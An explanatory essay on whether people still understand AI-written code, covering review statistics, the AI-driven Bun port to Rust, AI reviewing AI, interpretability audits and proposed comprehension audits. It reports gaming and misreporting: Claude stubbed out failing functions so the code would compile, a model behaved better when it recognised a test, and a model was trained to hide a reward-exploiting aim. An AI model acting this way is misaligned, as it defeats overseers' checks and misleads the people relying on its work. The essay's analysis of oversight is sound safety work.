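Until recently, ordinary software was a good example of knowledge spread across many people, because a person had written nearly every line. Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that OpenAI and Google also report shares of 75% or more. The companies measured these shares of code themselves, and they don't show what share of the decisions AI made.

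The figures also cover only who wrote the code. How much of it people still read matters more, because an engineer can understand a program by reading it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Selsam is one person, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

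Developers' average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, He et al. attribute an increase of about 46% to AI tools and the rest to company-wide changes. Developers started using the tools in different months, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same month. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

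The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of code reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The table converts the study's percentages into numbers of pull requests for every 100 the company handled before the goal was set.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
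| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more changes than before, so they were still putting effort into review. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Throughout the period, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

The company's measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that withdrew an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. However, developers withdraw a change only if somebody notices a fault and traces it to that change, so the withdrawal rate would not reveal code that works today but that nobody will know how to repair in two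 years. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because the company had made approval easier to get.

Studies of open-source projects have mixed results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that developers merge agents' pull requests faster than those written by people, but comment more on the work of four of the five agents studied. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by a person with AI are closed without an explicit review. Bodkin and colleagues found that comments per line declined in leading AI projects. The studies may disagree partly because they use different measures, since a long change can attract more comments in total but fewer per line.

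Code that no one has read can still be read, unlike the weights of a neural network. But people may not keep the skill to read it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found in randomised experiments that developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well and were worse at debugging. However, a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues found that code written with AI's help was no harder for other developers to extend.

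### The port of Bun

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the project's success, which he discloses.

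Nobody could have read all the new code in 11 days. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about a year of full-time work to read the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust that Bun now contains. Sumner read parts of it beside the original and relied on other checks for the rest:

- The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Claude corrected. It could not detect code that was valid but did the wrong thing. It also does not fully check blocks marked "unsafe", which hold about 4% of the code.
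- Two copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case they noticed that the program would release the same piece of memory twice.
- Bun already had more than 60,000 tests, written in a language that did not depend on Zig or Rust. On the first full run, 972 files of tests failed. Sumner merged the port only when they all passed on six platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

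The tests mattered most because they checked the behaviour that users wanted. Without such a check, Claude sometimes followed an instruction literally but missed its purpose. When Sumner asked it to get the code to compile, it replaced some functions that caused errors with empty ones, until he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

By July the team had fixed all 19 faults it knew the port had introduced. One came from an assertion, a line of code that checks whether something is true. In the Zig version, the line also added a file to a list. Claude translated it into a kind of Rust assertion that the compiler removes from the version users receive, so the file was never added to the list in that version. The program worked in debugging mode, but some users' web pages stopped updating properly. Another came from a temporary number that Claude had left in the code, which cut the maximum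 number of long filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272. A test on an ordinary project would not reach that limit, but some real projects did.

The tests could therefore miss a fault that appeared only in the users' version or at a scale nobody had tested. The 19 known faults are also weak evidence of how many remain.

Two days after the merge, Liu (2026) objected that no human had fully read the port's 6,755 commits, so when a strange bug appeared months later, nobody would know why. Sumner has a good answer to part of this, which is that Claude followed the old program closely, so people who understood the Zig version can find their way around the Rust one. But most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in the two languages and behaves differently, and there, knowledge of the Zig version could mislead a reader.

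Evidence from use has been encouraging so far. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code, its programming tool, since June, and Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy. Prisma, an outside company, tested both versions with a script that made the old one leak memory. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, while the new version's stayed below about 120 megabytes over 4,096. Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs found in the old one.

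The team has also kept finding things to repair. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a changelog for the week of the merge, lists patches for 36 security issues but does not show whether they predate the port. Bun's developers later ran its parsers 100 billion times on automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 fixes. The first stable release in Rust came in August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026). An update two weeks later resolved 202 issues (Jarred, *Bun v1.4.1*, 2026). An issue can be an old bug or a missing feature, so that number does not measure the quality of the port.

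Gergely concludes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a port like this needs very strong tests and a motivated engineer who knows the program well. It also needs an old program to copy. Sumner could settle most questions about what the new code should do by checking what the old code did, but a team writing a new product has no such reference.

### Whether AI can review AI

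A researcher at OpenAI who posts as roon wrote that people there had "really no choice" but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read the first copy's work. Giving the reviewer a separate context, as Sumner did, removes one source of shared error, because the reviewer has not seen the reasoning that produced the work. But both copies learned from the same data, and Elliot Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

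Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of bugs. If two reviewers miss bugs independently, only 4% get past both. Now suppose that half of the missed bugs, 10% of the total, are of a kind that the model never recognises. Each copy still misses 20%, but together they miss:

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² = 11%

The figure would still be 10% with ten copies. A second copy is worth having, but more copies soon add very little. In Sumner's project, two copies of Claude reviewed every line before it was committed, and at least 19 faults still reached the finished port.

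The compiler and the tests were more independent, since neither relies on a language model's judgement. The tests are less independent if the model that wrote the code also writes them, because it may misread a requirement the same way both times.

A company could measure the overlap. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues that developers direct an AI system to sabotage the developers' own research and see whether their oversight catches it. A company could similarly plant ordinary bugs and see whether reviewers catch them, though the results would apply only to bugs like those somebody had thought to plant.

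### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity. It could eventually turn some of what no one knows about a system into knowledge spread across many people. For now, its main use in an assurance argument is to test particular suspicions, such as whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent awareness of being tested, the model showed more bad behaviour.

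In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that scored its answers. One supposed flaw was that the programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams who did not know the aim tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using several methods, including tools that split the network's activity into features people can label. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed.

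The result strongly supports giving auditors more than chat access to a model. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained descriptions of the hidden aim. If an aim arose by accident, the training data might not describe it.

For an assurance argument, the important figure is how often a search would find a real problem. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and the search would find such an aim 75% of the time. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to:

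(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) = 2.7%

If the search would find 30% of such aims, the probability falls only to 7.2%. Nobody knows what share of naturally arising aims a search would find, and three successes by teams examining one model do not establish it. An interpretability result can therefore strengthen a safety case that has other evidence, but a search that finds nothing is not enough on its own.

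### Incident reports, liability and outside auditors

In Hardwig's example, Ann needs a reason to think that Ben is competent and honest, but she can't always get one by judging his work herself. Institutions can supply one by checking Ben, publishing his mistakes or penalising him for them. Only some of these measures are compulsory for AI developers.

| Institution | Required by law | Voluntary |
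|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Crashes of driverless cars in the United States; critical safety incidents at large AI developers in California; serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Detailed public accounts of smaller incidents and near misses |
| Liability | Compensation for harm from defective products, which EU law extends to software sold after 9 December 2026 | Extra insurance or promises to compensate |
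| Outside audit | Listed companies' accounts; certification of airliners | Management certificates and most independent testing of frontier AI models |

Incident reports are useful even when the developer can't explain what happened, because other companies can look for the same behaviour. The number of reports is harder to interpret. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, cited by Hindustan Times, counted 11.3 reported incidents of lost control a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. Nobody can tell whether each agent had become more likely to cause trouble without knowing how many agents were running and how closely people were watching them.

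Liability does not depend on anyone understanding the system either. Under the EU's new rules, an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. A company that sells a model it can't explain therefore bears more of the risk. But liability is a weak deterrent when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. If a company worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million.

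Auditors can act before harm occurs. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that its audits check whether management processes exist, not what staff understand. American bank regulators have long expected banks to manage the risks of their models, but their 2026 guidance leaves out generative AI and agents. India's central bank has proposed requiring banks to classify models partly by their autonomy and to be able to shut them down. In September the leaders of Norway and Finland called for compulsory testing before release, which would need new legislation.

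An auditor also has to be independent of the company it audits. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts.

Some laws already require people to understand the systems they operate or oversee. Nuclear reactor operators, for example, must pass examinations. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, but it does not specify how well. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that these duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Bodkin and colleagues found no published scheme for frontier AI that requires work to stop if the people responsible cannot show that they understand it.

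They propose one, called a comprehension audit:

1. An outside auditor selects a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training method.
2. The people responsible explain it in a meeting, without help from AI. One person need not know everything, but someone has to understand each important aspect.
3. The auditor grades their understanding. If it is inadequate, they must stop development of that work, and any release that depends on it, until they have put this right.
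4. Repeated failures lead to a wider suspension and the withdrawal of affected releases.

The second step directly tests knowledge that is spread across a team. An auditor can detect a widespread problem from a fairly small sample. If a team does not understand 20% of its work, ten randomly chosen pieces have an 89% chance of including at least one that it does not understand (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it does not understand 2%, the chance is only 18%, so the audit could easily miss a single dangerous gap. People can also explain their work fluently and be wrong about it. No trial has yet tested whether these audits reduce mistakes or mainly teach staff to prepare for an interview.

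Bodkin and colleagues expect a thorough understanding of a system's design and code, but do not require anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour better than the industry as a whole can. An auditor investigating OpenAI's email scripts could therefore establish what access the agent had, whether a monitor would have stopped the scripts, and which training changes came before them. They could also check whether OpenAI had tested its suspected explanation, for example by training a model without the suspected change and repeating the task many times. If the scripts no longer appeared, the company would have some evidence that the change had caused them, though it still could not trace the behaviour through the model's weights.
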